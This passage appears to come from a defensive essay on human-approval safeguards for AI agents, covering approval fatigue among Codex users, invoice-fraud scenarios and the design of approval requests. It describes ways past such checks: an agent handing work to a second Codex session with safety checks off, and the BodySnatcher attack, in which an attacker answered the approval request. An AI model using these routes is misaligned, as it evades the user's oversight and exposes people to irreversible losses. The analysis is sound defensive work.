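Meta's Rule of Two requires human approval when an agent needs all three risky properties, and AppOmni recommended human approval for ServiceNow agents that change records. Approval works only if the person reads the request, and people are less likely to do so when requests are frequent. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer refused about one request in a hundred. A person answering all 720 requests would approve many harmless actions in a row before reaching one they should refuse.

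Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users who faced many requests to approve commands switched to full access, which removes the sandbox. A sizable minority wrote a rule that approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Others approved commands they did not fully understand, because they were tired or lacked expertise. OpenAI has an interest in these findings because they support its automatic reviewer. The users were OpenAI's own staff, who are probably more skilled than most customers, so ordinary users are unlikely to be more careful.

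In a chain, permission to start an agent can amount to permission for everything that agent can do. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another Codex session with its safety checks off. The user would still have seen approval requests from the main agent, but that agent could have avoided them by giving the work to the second session.

Requests for the user's approval should therefore be rare and concern actions that are unusual and hard to reverse. An agent can pay an expected amount to the engineer's usual account without asking, but it should ask before paying a new payee or a changed account number, because the payment may be impossible to recover and a household changes payees only a few times a year. For similar reasons, it should ask before sending private documents to a new address, deleting files that have no backup, or giving an agent broader permissions.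 DelegateGuard follows a similar principle by requiring either the user's confirmation or a company rule for a new outside destination.

The content of an approval request matters as much as its timing. A user who sees "Pay heating engineer $480?" could easily approve the false invoice, because they expect that name and amount. A better request would show that the account number differs from the saved one, that the new number came from an email received that morning, and that the user has never paid it. The payment software should take these facts from its own records, because a summary by the email agent could repeat the stranger's claim. The request should also reach the user through a channel that no agent can write to or answer, such as a notification from the bank's app. The BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow worked partly because the attacker could answer the approval request.

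Even after a clear warning, the user needs to find out whether the engineer really changed banks, because neither agent can tell from the invoice. The user can check by calling the engineer on a number saved before the invoice arrived.
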